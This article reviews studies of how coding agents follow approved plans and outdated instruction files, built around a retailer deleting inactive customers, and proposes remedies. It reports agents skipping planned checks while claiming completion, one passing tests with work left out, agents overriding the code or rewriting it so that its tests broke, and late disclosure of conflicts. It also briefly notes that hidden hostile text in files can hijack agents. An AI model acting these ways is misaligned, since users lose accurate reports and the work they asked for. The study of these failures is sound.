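Waypoint's format alone may not explain the difference between the two types of plan, since developers asked for different kinds of things in each. The commitments that the agents broke are more informative. Six of the nine concerned planned tests, a final verification or delivering the work in small steps. Two concerned how to build the feature, and in the last, the agent left out an interface for restoring deleted bookmarks. That seems to be the only one of the 22 corrections to what the software should do that the agents missed.

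The agents thus followed the approved document fairly closely on what to build and less closely on how to check it. The retailer needs the opposite. The 90-day rule would very likely appear in the finished query, but the agent might skip a planned step such as "compare the list with recent phone orders before deleting".

An agent could also pass the tests without following the whole plan. One implementation passed every test even though the agent had stopped after the server-side work, leaving out the planned changes to the website and mobile app, and its code failed an automatic check for type errors.

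Coding agents also followed their instructions only partially on ANCHOR, a benchmark cited by Abdo and Brom. It sets constraints on matters such as the scope of the agents' changes, the order of work and how to validate it. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it met every scored constraint in only 19.0% of its tasks.

### Written instructions against evidence in the project

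During the work, an agent may find signs that the plan is wrong, such as the missing login dates. A study of outdated instruction files gives some idea of whether it would follow the plan or what it found.

An instruction file contains standing guidance that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, such as how to build the project and which conventions to use. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which this file contradicted the existing code. In one, the instruction was to report messages with the "print" command, but all the code used a logging system. The agent had to make four or five such choices in each project. Each kind of conflict was reversed in some projects, so an agent's preference for one option couldn't explain the results.

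Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's instruction file included one extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation and to report any inconsistencies.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
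| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict and followed the outdated file anyway, then mentioned the problem in its final reply, after it had written the code. In one reply, it described the existing files as the ones that "go against" the instructions. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

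Xu and Wu think this happens because of how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code presents the instruction file as instructions the model must follow, but the model receives the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over such output so that a hostile sentence hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. The large effect of the added sentence fits this explanation, since the projects and the outdated files were the same in both conditions.

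If an approved plan has the standing of an instruction, the 90-day agent might delete the customers as planned and mention only at the end that many of them had no login date. That disclosure would be honest, but too late for anyone who wasn't going to read the final message. This is an inference, because Xu and Wu tested conventions in code, and no person had approved the outdated line during the task. If the retailer's request is still in the conversation, any conflict between it and the plan would also be between two instructions, which the experiment didn't cover.

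The study applies more directly to plans that a team keeps in the project for later agents to read as instructions. Suppose the retailer discovers the mistake after a month and a programmer changes the code to use purchases, but nobody updates the spec. The next agent could treat the 90-day rule in the spec as the instruction and the corrected code as the error. If it behaved as Codex CLI did in those 20 runs, it would put the mistake back.

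Teams often neglect instruction files. Xu and Wu cite an analysis of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after being added, though many may still have been correct.

### Keeping the request beside the plan

The simplest remedy is to store the request with the plan. Anthropic's lesson on requirements and design uses roughly this approach, with one file for the intent behind a project and another for the spec Claude drafts from it. The product owner then checks whether the spec solves the stated problem and whether it answers each open question or carries it forward. In the lesson's example, the spec has a table that matches each constraint in the intent with the part of the design that meets it.

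For the mailing list, such a table might pair "stop paying for emails to people who never buy" with "remove customers after 90 days without a login", and the mismatch would be hard to miss. If the table began with "remove inactive customers" instead, the two entries would seem to match. The intent file is therefore most useful when it states the purpose in the requester's own words, since a version the agent has reworded may already contain the misreading.

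The lesson gives no figures on how many mistakes this practice catches, and the Waypoint trial shows how it can fail. One developer, using an ordinary plan mode, asked the agent to copy the whole ticket into the plan and check the finished work against every requirement. The accepted plan included this check, but Felder and colleagues found that the agent never carried it out. A team that wants this check would be safer assigning it to a person, or to software that reports the task as finished only after the check is done.

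Another model could make the comparison, but Cuadron and Gupta's results are discouraging. When models judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the ten models accepted most of the wrong code, and the other three rejected about half of the correct code. Comparing a plan with a short request may be easier, particularly for a model that has seen only the request, but the model would still have to guess what "inactive" means.

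A short message from outside helped much more. When the researchers told an agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Repeating the message brought smaller and smaller gains. For the two models on which the researchers compared both methods, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

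The messages in this experiment came from hidden tests with known answers. The retailer has no such tests but knows the answers they would check for. Saying "The woman who phones every month is on this list" is equivalent to naming the failing test, and it gives the agent far more information than "this is wrong". Cuadron and Gupta also advise users to try each result before requesting something that builds on it. The retailer would therefore look at who came off the mailing list before asking for the win-back email.

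Changing what the agent sees during the work is easier still. Xu and Wu's sentence reversed the agents' behaviour by stating which source had priority. A retailer could add a similar one: "If the plan conflicts with my original request or with what you find in the database, stop and ask me." None of these studies tested such a sentence. It would work only if the agent noticed the conflict, which was easy when the file specified one command and every module used another. An agent that has misread the request may see no conflict between it and the plan. The clause about the database seems more promising, because an agent could see that many login dates were missing however it interpreted the request.

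In Liu and colleagues' study, repeating the plan every few steps kept agents on course, but if the plan rests on a misreading of the request, the reminders would also reinforce that mistake. A related experiment could test a tool that repeats the request instead, or both. This would probably help most in long tasks, where the retailer's one sentence might otherwise be hundreds of pages back in the conversation.

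The last remedy is to ask for approval again when an important assumption changes. Anthropic's lesson on plan mode tells teams to update the stored plan whenever the work departs from it, and suggests an automatic check to keep the two consistent. That protects later readers from an outdated plan. But if the agent updates the plan, it may add decisions that the approver won't see unless they review the plan again.

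Abdo and Brom also ran into the opposite problem. Their workflow had no rule for accepting changes once a round of tasks had begun, so their own requests during the work often showed up as undeclared changes. In some features, the main agent dealt with this by adding numbered amendments to the task list, which Abdo and Brom then approved. They propose formalizing this so that an amendment takes effect only after the user accepts it, but they haven't tested the proposal.

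If a tool asked for approval again after every change, people might soon approve out of habit, so the tool would have to distinguish changes to the goal from changes to the details. A plan that labels its assumptions, as Waypoint's do, helps the tool do this. If the 90-day plan listed "customers who still buy from the shop also log in" as an assumption and named a query to test it, the query would show that the assumption was false as soon as it reached the first phone order. The agent could then stop before the deletion and show the retailer the names of a few customers who still buy but don't log in.
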